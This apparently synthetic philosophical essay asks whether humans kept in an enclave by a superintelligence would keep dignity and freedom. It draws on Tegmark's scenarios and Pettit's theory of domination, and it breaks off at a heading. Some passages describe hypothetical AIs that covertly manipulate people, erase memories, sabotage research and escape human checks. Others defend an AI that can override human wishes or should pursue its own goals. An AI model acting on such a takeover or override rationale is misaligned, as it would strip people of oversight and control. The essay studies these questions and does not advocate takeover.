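# Zoo, Reservation or Sovereign State: Would a Protected Human Enclave Preserve Dignity?

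## What a protected human enclave would be

A protected human enclave is a hypothetical territory, or share of resources, that a superintelligence would leave to humans and promise not to interfere with, even though it could overrun humanity. A superintelligence is a mind, or a group of minds, that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have described enclaves ranging from a large zoo to a set of human-only regions with their own laws. They disagree about whether the people inside would be free, and how much that would matter if life there were good.

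In this report, "protector" means the stronger party, whatever its motive. It may like humans, find them interesting, or simply have no use for the land. "Interference" means deliberately removing, replacing or penalising an option that someone would otherwise have, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning. A protector interferes with people if it jails them for pursuing a line of research or secretly wipes their notes. Declining to cure their diseases is not interference in this sense, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

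Promises between people usually have some backing, such as a court or a reputation to lose. The residents of an enclave could not enforce their protector's promise and might not even notice if it were broken. They would have to rely on whatever reasons the protector had for keeping it.

### Pets, horses and dogs

The best-known version of the fear that people in this position would be pets comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon after that have incalculable powers. Other researchers told Darrach it would take more like fifteen years. No such machine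 existed by either date.

The remark about pets has lasted much better than the forecast, but people tend to repeat it without its context. Darrach was describing computers that direct a nation's economy or nuclear defences, and what might happen if one of them rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Even without malice, a machine able to write its own programs could write one that overrode its ethical instructions. People could not simply switch it off, because Minsky compared shutting down a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food. Once computers had control, Minsky said, people might never get it back and would survive at the machines' "sufferance". He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

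Samuel Butler, the English novelist, had made much the same comparison 107 years earlier. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, which he signed "Cellarius", man becomes to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler thought people would probably be better off that way. He argued that owners mostly treat their animals kindly, and that machines would have a strong reason to do the same because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler still ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is already impossible, human servitude has begun.

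Butler's machines treat people well because the machines depend on them. A superintelligence of the kind Minsky had in mind would not need people, so humans would lose the only bargaining power they had with Butler's machines, and the superintelligence would need some other reason to treat them well.

### Four of Tegmark's scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) offers the most detailed set of scenarios, describing twelve ways the world might look after the race to build human-level AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a line or two. Humanity dies out in some of them, and nobody ever builds a superintelligence in others. In four, a dominant superintelligence lets humans live alongside it, though on very different terms in each.

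In Tegmark's **zookeeper** scenario, an all-powerful AI rules and the humans know it. They feel like zoo animals and sometimes lament their fate. Tegmark explains that keeping them alive takes almost none of the AI's resources, and that it may want a small breeding population for the same reason people keep pandas in zoos and vintage computers in museums. The AI supplies food, safety and just enough stimulation to make the humans interesting to observe. Tegmark expects their lives to be worse than they could be, since today's zoos put the visitors' happiness ahead of the panda's. He lists no prohibitions, but confinement already determines most of what the humans may do.

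A second route to the same outcome is more disturbing because it starts from good intentions. Designers build a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy as it improves itself. The AI does this by confining them to a "happiness factory" of virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth for other purposes.

The **protector god** also has nearly unlimited power, but it hides, and many people doubt that it exists. In one version it has erased their knowledge of it. It tries to make humans happy, but intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control. Had it existed in the 1930s, Tegmark suggests, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It might prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that everyone attributes to luck, or plant the idea for a useful invention in someone's sleep. To stay hidden, the AI must let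 some preventable suffering happen, much as the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game* let some German attacks on convoys go ahead to avoid revealing what they knew. It announces no rules, but in effect it forbids humans to catch up with it. They can have only the technology they can reinvent and understand for themselves, and the AI may slow their progress to stay far enough ahead to avoid detection.

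Humans under the **gatekeeper** govern themselves, but they can't create another superintelligence. The gatekeeper's only goal is to prevent this while interfering as little as it can. It watches for attempts and first spreads ideas in praise of human self-determination. If researchers persist, it discourages them, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing memories of their progress from their brains. Tegmark imagines a public controversy over whether to build such a machine, so people would presumably know about it at the start, though they might not notice it at work. The ban also keeps robot helpers slightly below human intelligence and stops technology from advancing past a ceiling. If spreading through space turns out to need superintelligent help, humanity never leaves the Solar System. The gatekeeper is a "protector" only in a loose sense, since it would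 let humans inflict great suffering on one another, or go extinct, as long as they built no rival.

Tegmark's **libertarian utopia** comes closest to a full enclave. Many superintelligent AIs compete and cooperate in "machine zones", which they mostly own and where nobody else can challenge their power. There are also human-only zones and mixed zones, which are full of robots, humans and hybrids of the two. The AIs have agreed on only one rule, the protection of private property, which covers humans too. The human-only zones exist because groups of people banded together early on and forbade the sale of property in their area to non-humans. These zones also ban technologically enhanced bodies and machines with human-level intelligence or above. The residents therefore live under prohibitions that humans created. They know that the other zones exist but understand little of what happens there.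 Relative to the residents, the machines are richer than Bill Gates is relative to a homeless beggar. Yet most residents live better than most people do today, with little poverty and cures for most diseases.

Tegmark doubts that this would last, because he sees no clear reason for machines that need nothing from humans to keep respecting their property. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has guessed that AIs will respect humans for creating them. Tegmark replies that people feel no such gratitude to their DNA, whose goals they thwart when they use birth control. The machines could also empty the human zones without breaking the rule. They could offer luxury in exchange for land or encourage political campaigns to legalise land sales, and even a committed opponent of technology might sell a field to save a sick child. Under the definition given above, an honest offer of this kind is not interference,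 because it adds an option and takes none away. A protector that fully keeps its promise of non-interference may therefore protect the people inside but not the enclave.

### Zoo, reservation, sovereign state

Arrangements like these could be described as a zoo, a reservation or a sovereign state. In a zoo, a keeper holds the inhabitants for the keeper's own purposes, such as amusement, study or the preservation of a rare species. On a reservation, the inhabitants run many of their own affairs, but another government has the final say and can, at least in law, expand or reduce their powers. A sovereign state has no legal superior, though it may have a neighbour strong enough to conquer it quickly.

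How comfortable people are in an enclave does not determine whether it is a zoo, a reservation or a sovereign state. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, the benevolent dictator, an AI runs the whole world for the sake of human flourishing. People choose among sectors devoted to art, learning, religion or parties, and most find their lives meaningful. Tegmark still calls this Earth a "highly enriched zoo environment". The word "zoo" is a little stretched here, since the AI's purpose is the good of the people it keeps, but both that purpose and the theory of what is good for them are the AI's.

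The gatekeeper's world looks most like a reservation, with one subject reserved to the gatekeeper. The human-only zones look most like states because their residents made their own laws and no machine claims authority over them. However, the property rule that protects the zones came from an agreement among the AIs, and only the AIs could enforce it, which weakens the resemblance. The protector god's world is the hardest to classify. Its people hold elections and write constitutions, mistakenly believing that they answer to no one. They might count as sovereign if sovereignty is a matter of law and recognition, but not if it requires having the final decision, which belongs to the god.

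Sovereignty is a community's authority to make and enforce its own rules in its territory, without legal subordination to anyone else. Autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their own life by their own reasons and values. A community can be sovereign while its members have little autonomy, as in an independent tyranny. Captivity is confinement by another who controls the confined being's movement and the main conditions of its life. People who think protection can leave self-rule intact have to explain why an enclave would not meet that description. Domination, a term that the political philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop, means being subject to a power that can interfere with one's choices and that one cannot control, even if it never interferes.

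### Welfare and standing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* sorts the meanings of the word into four broad families: a graceful or composed bearing, living up to standards of character, high rank, and a worth or status that all humans share without having to earn it. Only the last is at stake in an enclave, because a person can be dignified in the other senses even in a cage.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall takes the shared status to be a standing to make claims on other people, and traces the idea to the natural lawyer Samuel Pufendorf. When we tell someone "you must let me speak", we already treat that person as a responsible being who can answer, and we expect the same in return. Pufendorf observed in 1672 that the last resort of a man under insult is usually to say, "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself." Dignity in this sense is the standing of a being who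 is owed respect and a say in its own life, which is different from being well looked after.

A prisoner in a humane jail eats well, sleeps warm and sees a doctor every month, while a citizen across the road has a bad tooth and overdue rent. The prisoner has more welfare, at least for now. But the citizen can vote, take the landlord to court, move to another town or refuse to open the door, while the prisoner cannot decide when the lights go out. Giving the prisoner better food or paying the citizen's rent would improve their welfare without changing their standing.

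Welfare and standing affect each other. A citizen poor enough to need the landlord's goodwill starts to speak more carefully around the landlord, and so loses some standing. But Butler's "better off" is a claim only about welfare, and it could be true of every horse in England without giving any of them standing. Minsky's remark covers both, since "lucky" describes how the machines would treat people and "sufferance" describes people's standing in relation to them.

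### Where the disagreement lies

There are four main positions on such an enclave. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that a protector with the power to interfere at will is a master, however kindly it behaves. Defenders of a good protector reply that safety, health and broad freedom of choice are worth having even under a superior power. Others object that a safe enclave would shut humanity out of most of what it might have done or become. A fourth view is that a protected enclave could still govern itself, as some small states do while relying on a larger one for their defence.

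Four questions divide them. Does having power over people take away their freedom even if the power is never used? Can people's choices matter when someone else has set the limits on them? May the people inside leave, or alter their bodies and minds, even beyond the human range? And does it matter why the protector spared them?

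## The objection that a kind protector is still a master

The objection to a kind protector draws on Roman writers, who held that a slave with an indulgent master was still a slave, because whatever the slave did depended on the master's continuing to allow it. Philip Pettit and other philosophers have built on this idea a theory of republican freedom, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. Its main rival is negative freedom, the absence of actual (or, on some versions, likely) interference. People whose protector kept its promise for ever would lose no freedom by the negative standard, but they would be unfree from the first day by the republican one.

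### Pettit's definition of domination

In *Republicanism*, Pettit (1997) holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) argues that a choice is not free if someone else can interfere with it at will, even if they never do. He uses an image from Isaiah Berlin, the best-known theorist of negative freedom, who compared the options in a free choice to open doors. Suppose every door is open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. Berlin's theory counts the choice as free, but Pettit's does not, because anyone who walks through a door does so only with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power standby control.

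In the 1997 book, Pettit calls interference arbitrary if the agent can choose it or not at its own pleasure, with nothing forcing it to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. By this definition, interference can be arbitrary without being capricious or unfair. A kind master may think hard about what is good for a slave, but nothing makes him do so. Pettit later preferred the word "uncontrolled". Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains "arbitrary" as "unchecked" and distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. The second phrase suggests a power to do wrong, whereas Pettit means a power that nobody holds in check, whether or not its holder ever does wrong.

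If an employer could sack staff for their political opinions but never does, the staff speak freely because the employer lets them. A law against such dismissals would make them less dependent, but a kinder employer would not. Pettit worries most about unchecked power over what he calls the basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking their minds, moving house and changing jobs.

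### Why a fair state's laws need not dominate

Pettit denies that this definition makes every government a master, even though no single citizen can stop a state from taxing or jailing them. In his view, a fair state constantly interferes with people, but it does not do so at will if the citizens together control it.

Pettit describes three powers that such a state would have to lose. Corralling power lets a state keep people inside its borders, and a constitutional right to leave removes it. Discriminatory power lets a state target whomever it likes, and general laws and independent courts can restrain it. A state without either power could still impose any uniform laws it pleased, which Pettit calls discretionary power. Elections check this power, as does people's freedom to challenge decisions in court, in the press or on the street.

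Some citizens will still lose. Suppose the government decides to build a prison next to your house. Pettit's "tough-luck test" is whether you have good reason to think that the system, working properly, would have made the same decision even if nobody in office bore you any ill will. The test protects you only if you have an equal share in controlling the system, and that protection doesn't depend on officials being kind. Pettit offers this as a sketch of how a state could avoid dominating its people, and many existing states would fall short of it.

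### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow applies this theory to Minsky's remark about pets. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is coming. AI researchers call the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence goes on caring about human interests the Friendly AI problem, and Sparrow argues that even a complete solution would leave people unfree.

Sparrow begins with a pet that has the run of the house. Its owner may love it, but it runs and plays only because its owner allows it. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. He even says that to be a pet is to be enslaved.

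Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, so a friendly AI's power could be arbitrary even if the AI interfered only when this served people's interests. Such power is compatible with people's freedom only if they could resist it when it stopped serving their interests. This seems to be the right reading of Pettit, who asks whether anything forces the powerful to consider others. A dictator's good character does not meet this test, because no one else controls it.

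Perhaps the AI could consult people first. It would ask what they wanted, listen to their debates and then carry out their decisions, acting as an executive rather than a legislature. Sparrow concedes that there is something in this, since people can obviously use AI as a tool for their own ends. But republicans want power to be "hostage to reason", and he thinks both halves of the phrase matter. A government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept. If it fails to convince them, they must also be able to stop it, and in the last resort to overthrow it. A superintelligence might listen better than any parliament has ever done. It could also defeat any attempt to remove it, so its attention to human wishes would remain a courtesy. (Sparrow also considers an AI that could never want to harm people, and admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits.)

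Sparrow then applies Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow notes that an AI would have no eyes to meet, and that staring into its security cameras would hardly reassure anyone that it saw them as an equal.

He treats the test as a guide to whether people feel dominated, and assumes these feelings are usually accurate. Pettit's version is stricter because it depends on whether people have good reason for fear. A citizen with secure rights passes even if he is timid, and a slave fails even if he is defiant. The difference matters for Tegmark's protector god, because many people doubt that it exists and so can hold their heads high and fear nobody. Pettit would still count them as unfree, because on his account people can be under another's power without knowing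 it. He does require the dominating party to know what it can do, but a hidden god would meet that requirement.

People who live at someone's mercy also try to please them. Dogs and cats try to please their owners to be fed, and Sparrow expects humans to pander to a superintelligence in the same way. People might live in fear that their luck would run out, and would find it harder to make plans while wondering how their superiors would react. He adds that many women and many employees already know what this is like. This is the most vivid part of the paper, but pandering is better treated as a symptom of being in someone's power than as the objection itself. People would have no reason to flatter a machine that flattery could not influence, but they would still be in its power.

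Sparrow concludes that concern for human freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He considers trying to make the machine friendly a distraction. He grants that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but says they should regard this as a threat, not a promise. His argument up to this point establishes a loss of freedom, which justifies a ban only if the benefits of superintelligence could not outweigh it. He also assumes that people should want to be free of all domination, which defenders of a good protector deny.

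### A protector outside the border

Sparrow writes about friendly AI in general, and mostly has in mind a machine that rules people or lives among them. An enclave differs because its protector stays outside and leaves the residents to govern themselves.

The enclave's residents could have elections, independent courts and laws against unfair dismissal. They could provide one another with everything Pettit asks of a fair state, so that a tenant could look a landlord in the eye. Much of the domination in people's lives comes from spouses, bosses, officials and other people, and an enclave could deal with that as well as any existing country does. Since pets cannot make laws, a closer comparison might be a slave whose master has moved abroad and left the slave to run the farm.

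The pressure to please would also change. If the protector wanted nothing from the residents and did not watch them, individuals would have no reason to flatter it, but their government would probably still defer to it. A parliament might shelve a bill on brain implants because nobody knew how the protector would react, and its members might never say that this was the reason.

A border leaves the protector's power to interfere intact, because it marks only where the protector has chosen to stop. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree that varies in several ways. A mugger's power over someone on a dark street is brief, while other kinds rest on a lasting inequality. Some agents can only penalise a choice, others can abolish it, and some can interfere only at considerable loss or risk to themselves. A superintelligence next door would rank near the top on all these measures. It would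 not even need to cross the border, since Pettit also counts deception and manipulation as interference, and it could restrict the enclave's choices by feeding its scientists false data.

A protector's distance frees the residents from domination only if it removes the protector's capacity to interfere. For Pettit, you are dominated if an existing agent is able to interfere with you, but not if such an agent might someday appear. Every community lives with the possibility that a stronger power will appear, and has reason to worry in proportion to how likely that is. A protector that left for another galaxy and destroyed its means of return would leave the residents in roughly that position. If it stayed in orbit with its machines intact, it would dominate them, however little attention it gave them.

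The theory also applies across a border. Pettit argues that peoples, too, should enjoy non-domination in relation to one another, under an international order that secures it. The residents could therefore be free in relation to one another and their government, but collectively unfree in relation to the protector. The protector promises not to corral them, single any of them out or change the rules on them, but it keeps the power to do all three. If it took a river valley, the farmers who lost their land could not regard the loss as tough luck under a system they helped to control, because no such system would exist.

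### Nobody to check the protector

This argument depends on two premises: nobody can check the protector, and a power counts against freedom even if its holder never uses it.

Several recent papers support the claim about checks. In one of them, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare humans trying to control a superintelligence that is determined to resist them to small children trying to control an adult. They think people would have a chance to stop such a machine only before it became superintelligent. Their analogy is not proof, but the argument about an enclave hardly needs proof, because the protector is by definition able to overrun the enclave.

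Human rulers depend on people who can refuse to obey them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. A protector that needed nobody inside the enclave would have no reason to fear a strike or a mutiny there. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a bargaining model in which mutually beneficial cooperation ends once the AI neither needs humans nor cares about them. The paper allows that humans might still avoid ending up worse off if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have, or if laws still bind it after they have lost their leverage. The first condition is roughly what an enclave promises, but a republican would object that people can keep all their land and still lose their freedom. Binding laws would answer that objection,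 but someone or something would have to enforce them.

Much of the recent work applying republican freedom to AI deals with present-day systems. *Digital Domination* (2025), for example, is about the algorithms behind advertising and social media, which are run by companies that a legislature can still regulate. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) instead imagines a superintelligence with a limited constitutional job, such as watching for threats to human survival. Human governments keep all their other powers and must renew the arrangement periodically. The machine resembles Tegmark's gatekeeper, except that humans have a formal right to dissolve the arrangement. Rost assumes that the machine is at least trying to do its job, but argues that it would still dominate people. When an ordinary public body has too much power, republicans recommend reform, such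 as a narrower mandate or new officials. Rost writes that this prescription "loses its target" if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

Rost argues that checks on power depend on a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those who are governed. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see the inflation rate and replace the bank's governor, so one check survives when another fails. Every check on a superintelligence relies on people being able to judge what it is doing, so if they can't, the checks fail together. Rost concludes that Pettit's theory assumes comparable minds and that nobody has yet worked out what contesting a decision would mean without them. Rost is more cautious than Sparrow, who applies the theory as it stands.

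One might object that a being defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards. This shows that the standards can distinguish between cases, but not that they are suitable for judging such a being.

Oversight would be easier in an enclave than under Rost's arrangement, because residents would need only to notice a breach of the promise, not assess a stream of superhuman decisions. However, they would lack even a formal right to dismiss the protector. Rost also describes how limits on such a machine could wear away lawfully, as legislatures impressed by its results vote to give it more work. In a crisis, it might also exceed its mandate and would probably win approval afterwards. An enclave parliament facing an epidemic might vote to ask its protector for help,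 and the protector could provide it without breaking any promise.

Rost suggests that several superintelligences restraining one another might do better than one. Tegmark's machine zones, where many AIs uphold a single property rule, are an example. On Pettit's theory, drivers as a group do not dominate cyclists, because although they collectively keep to the rules of the road, they have no shared plan to attack cyclists. Machines that stopped one another from seizing human land might stand in the same relation to the residents. By the letter of the theory, they would not dominate anyone as a group until they had a shared plan to seize the land. But superintelligent machines might agree on one in seconds, and the residents would have no part in enforcing the rule that protected them. This is the most promising way to challenge the premise that nothing can check a protector, but it makes the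 residents' safety depend on continued disagreement among the machines.

### A power that nobody uses

The claim that power reduces freedom even when unused is more controversial, and most critics of republican freedom have focused on it. Pettit separates two grounds for concern about a powerful neighbour. One is the chance that it will interfere, which varies with the evidence about its intentions. The other is being in its power, which he thinks remains a concern however small that chance becomes. Someone who accepts only the first will think that a protector certain to keep its word doesn't reduce anyone's freedom. Pettit and Sparrow think the protector's reliability can make the residents safer but not free.

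## The reply that a good protector is worth having

Someone could accept everything Pettit and Sparrow say about freedom and still want a good protector. People often give up some freedom for other things, and an end to war and most diseases might be worth giving up a great deal of it. In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people want to be "the family pet" and have someone look after them.

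It is hard to tell how many people agree. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) invited readers to pick their favourite of the twelve scenarios in his book, and 14,866 people had answered when he published the results. Respondents chose to take part, and many presumably came because of the book, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public wants. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a national survey of 2,000 American adults. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and most did not support developing human-level AI until it was proved safe and controllable. A person could hold that view and still welcome a kind protector if one existed.

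Luck compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People fly even though a crash would kill them, because the best case is a safe arrival and the odds are good. If the best case were a hijacking in which everyone was freed after a few traumatic days, people would stay home whatever the odds of a crash. If Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be a bad outcome, building one is like boarding that plane.

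### Putting God in the machine's place

Luck puts God in the place of the friendly superintelligence and asks whether Sparrow's argument still works. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being. Swinburne thinks goodness follows from these properties, because such a being would know the best thing to do and no irrational impulse could stop it from acting on that knowledge. Luck's God must be able to intervene in the world but need never do so.

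All of Sparrow's main reasons also apply to God. God's goodness gives humans no control over God. Even if God consulted people before acting, they could not overthrow God if they disliked the result, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects this to trouble "pro-theists", his term for people who want there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one. He also notes that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could keep a state free of domination, though Luck accepts that this may have been rhetorical.

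This kind of argument works only on people who find its conclusion hard to accept. There may be many such people, since Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, observes that many atheists and agnostics seem to regret that there is no God. But some people accept the conclusion gladly. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, in *God and the State*, written in 1871, argued that a master remains a master however liberal he tries to be. Reversing a famous line of Voltaire's, he wrote that "if God really existed, it would be necessary to abolish him". He would have objected to a wise machine too. He imagined an academy of brilliant scientists who wrote perfect laws out of pure love of truth, and he called the idea a monstrosity, partly because people would be obeying laws they revered without understanding.

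A milder version of this view has academic defenders. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that he hoped there was no God and did not want the universe to be like that. Kahane suggests that people who have built their lives around independence, privacy and solitude might reasonably feel the same, because a God who knew all their thoughts could rob those lives of meaning. *Should We Want God Not to Exist?* (Luck and Ellerby, 2012) argues that people may hope there is no God even if they believe the world would be worse without one, provided they are not certain of this and hope to be wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism*, philosophers have not agreed on whether God's existence would be a good thing.

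Even people who want a God may not want a protector. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons for wanting God, including an afterlife, final justice for people wronged on Earth, and assurance that no suffering is pointless. A protector that kept its promise not to interfere would offer none of these. God is also good by definition, whereas a machine's goodness would depend on how well its designers did their work.

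The parallel does show something more modest, which is that anyone who would welcome God must think that being under a superior power does not by itself make a world undesirable. They can still count it as a drawback. A person might think that God's existence would be worse for her in some respects but better overall, and she could think the same about a protector.

### An AI that can refuse

Luck's own solution is to deny that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity builds a friendly AI that cannot act against human interests. The technologies it helps create make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one, and in time they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In a second version, which is otherwise the same, the AI can act against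 human interests when appropriate, and it prevents the attacks.

Luck thinks the future with the AI that can refuse is clearly the better one, even though that AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while still allowing a good superior power to step in when that is right. Such a power would not correct every wrong. Luck thinks it should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child slightly too harshly, because in that case the parent's freedom matters more.

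Most people would probably share Luck's judgement about the two futures. However, both include a superintelligence that helps to create the technologies that corrupt people. Sparrow recommends not building one at all, and a humanity without one might never be able to conquer a galaxy. The example shows that if we must have a superintelligence, we should not want it to obey us in everything, but it does not show that having one is better than having none.

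The aliens are also the main beneficiaries in Luck's example. Republicans don't object to a power that stops people from killing others, as police forces do, but they want the people subject to that power to share control of it. A body in which humans and aliens had an equal say could stop the war without dominating anyone. Luck could reply that nobody could control a superintelligence in that way. His example would then give a reason to accept domination in an emergency, but it wouldn't count against the republican preference for shared control.

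An enclave raises a further difficulty, because its protector has promised not to interfere, whereas Luck's ideal protector interferes whenever that is right. If the enclave's protector kept its word strictly, it would let the parent with the cigarette carry on. If it made exceptions for cruelty, the residents would depend on its judgement about which cruelties were bad enough to stop. The promise could cover only what residents did to one another, leaving the protector free to stop attacks on outsiders. That would resolve the alien case but not the case of the child.

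Luck thinks a superintelligence would distinguish right from wrong interference more clearly than people do, but the people it interferes with might have no way to check its judgment. In a short published reply, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call the idea of being "rightly dominated" highly problematic if we understand how the machine works, and even more so if we don't.

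### Parents and children

Luck supports optimal freedom with the example of parents' power over their children. He draws on *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, in which the political philosopher Anca Gheaus (2020) accepts that parents dominate their children and argues that nobody could end this completely without harming the children.

Gheaus adjusts the definition of domination for young children. Because they cannot authorise or control the power adults hold over them, she asks instead whether that power is bound to serve their interests. Parents can often set those interests back with impunity. They make countless small decisions, many on the spot, and sometimes, for example, choose the family outing they prefer themselves. The state could prevent this only by watching families constantly, which would destroy the intimacy children need. Children therefore have an interest in being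 raised by people with some dominating power over them, though not in having that power used against them.

Gheaus still calls this domination regrettable and wants as little of it as possible. She thinks children should get more choices as they mature. She also thinks parents should not be able to shut other caring adults out of a child's life, because a child with only one source of care has no one else to rely on when that care fails. She suggests good day care for every child, or a non-religious form of godparenting, so that several adults would care for each child and none could veto the others.

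These conditions would be hard for a protector to meet. Children depend less on their parents each year, and most parents expect to deal with another adult eventually. Humans in an enclave might never catch up with a superintelligence, and Tegmark's gatekeeper exists to make sure they don't. A single protector would also have the monopoly that Gheaus objects to. Several superintelligences might do better if none could keep the others away. They would then be a little like godparents. Close personal care of a child requires parental power, but a protector that stays outside the border provides no such care. Gheaus thinks adults may also accept some domination for the sake of love, but adds that they can leave.

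Luck accepts much of this. He says children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, so kindly domination may be permissible for children but wrong for adults. He notes that someone could argue that humans are too immature to govern themselves compared with a superintelligence, but he does not argue this himself. He uses the example of parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

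He claims only that, with the right kind of agent in charge, the loss of freedom would not be what made a friendly superintelligence bad. He does not claim that it would be good. He says it might be very bad, and he is not especially confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. Even this limited claim goes further than Gheaus does, since she holds that justified domination is still a loss, which other goods outweigh.

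### How much power people have now

Another defence of life under a good protector starts from how little most people already control. If someone in an ordinary job resigns, a similar worker takes their place. Their shopping does not move prices, and their vote almost never decides an election. They can lose their home in a recession they neither understand nor influence, and they had no say in the spread of smartphones. Yet most people are reasonably happy, and they find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies without shaping world history. If distant bankers and officials make the big decisions today, having machines make them instead may not matter much to most people, provided people still receive a decent share of what the machines produce.

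This reply is persuasive as a claim about happiness. It is stronger for an enclave than for a world that machines run directly, because residents would still have human employers and politicians. In an enclave of a million people, each vote would count for more than it does in most countries now.

But people who are powerless individually can gain power by acting together. An airline can replace any one of its pilots, but it cannot fly if they all refuse to work. Governments also depend on their citizens collectively, though one that lives on oil revenue needs them less and often listens to them less. If a protector needed nobody, all the residents acting together would have no more power over it than one of them alone.

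From a republican point of view, the argument is also wrong to focus on whether one person can change an outcome. Pettit requires only that citizens have an equal share in controlling the government, not that each can change the result of an election. Similarly, market prices do not dominate shoppers merely because no single shopper can move them, since no one is deciding what a shopper may do. In an enclave, there would be an agent that could decide what residents may do.

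### The decline of aristocracies

Matthew Barnett defended a peaceful loss of human power in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. He compared humanity to the aristocracies that lost influence during the industrial revolution. Their share of power fell, but the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett also thinks AIs may have interests that matter morally. He compares humans to parents, where Luck compares them to children, and thinks we should let AIs grow up and pursue their own goals lawfully.

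Barnett expects humans to live on what they own, as retired people live on savings, and to rely on the law for protection. He points out that everyone already depends on the law this way. If the rest of the world decided to kill you and take your possessions, you could not stop it, yet you probably don't live in fear of this.

The comparison with aristocrats works best for countries such as Britain, where their decline was peaceful. In revolutionary France and Russia, many nobles lost their estates and some lost their lives. Where the decline was peaceful, the people who displaced the aristocrats were other humans who needed the same courts and police. The rest of the world is also made up of individuals, each as weak against all the others as you are, so nearly everyone has a reason to keep the law working. Pensions have similar support, because most workers expect to grow old. Superintelligences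 would not expect to become human, and they could uphold the law among themselves while leaving humans out.

Ian Turner raised this problem in the same discussion, asking whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitats. They obviously could not have, but humans would have the advantage of writing the first laws. Machines might also keep those laws out of convenience, since they would gain less by seizing human property as its share of the economy shrank.

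Turner also asked whether humans could keep their property if superintelligences were better at managing capital. If the machines earned higher returns and reinvested them, the human share of wealth would keep shrinking even if nobody broke a law. People might not become poor, because a tiny share of an enormous economy could be worth more than everything humans own today.

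## The objection that a safe enclave is too small a future

Some people object to an enclave even if life inside would be good and free. Its share of resources could make every resident rich and still be almost nothing compared with what humanity might have had. They call this outcome permanent disempowerment, meaning a future in which humanity survives, perhaps comfortably, but can never gain a large share of resources or influence.

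Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, argues that a safe enclave is a likely result if AI development continues on its present course. Nesov reasons that the species now under threat are mostly ones that take a lot of resources to preserve, and that factory-farmed animals suffer because people get something valuable out of them. A superintelligence would have no such use for humans and could keep them with almost none of its resources, so even a slight regard for them would be enough. Nesov also expects the enclave to be about as good a place as its resources allow, which might include leaving people some hard problems to solve for themselves.

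In the comments under the essay, Nesov guessed that there was a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe, and perhaps a 1% chance of a future that warps humanity against its own wishes. That leaves more than three-quarters for permanent disempowerment. Others think an outcome between extinction and a real share of power is much less likely. One commenter called the balance very fragile, since an AI that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and one that valued them slightly more would give them a say. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that humans would probably not survive for long once AIs controlled the future. The objection is about what a comfortable enclave would lack, however likely it is to exist.

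### What a fixed share of matter limits

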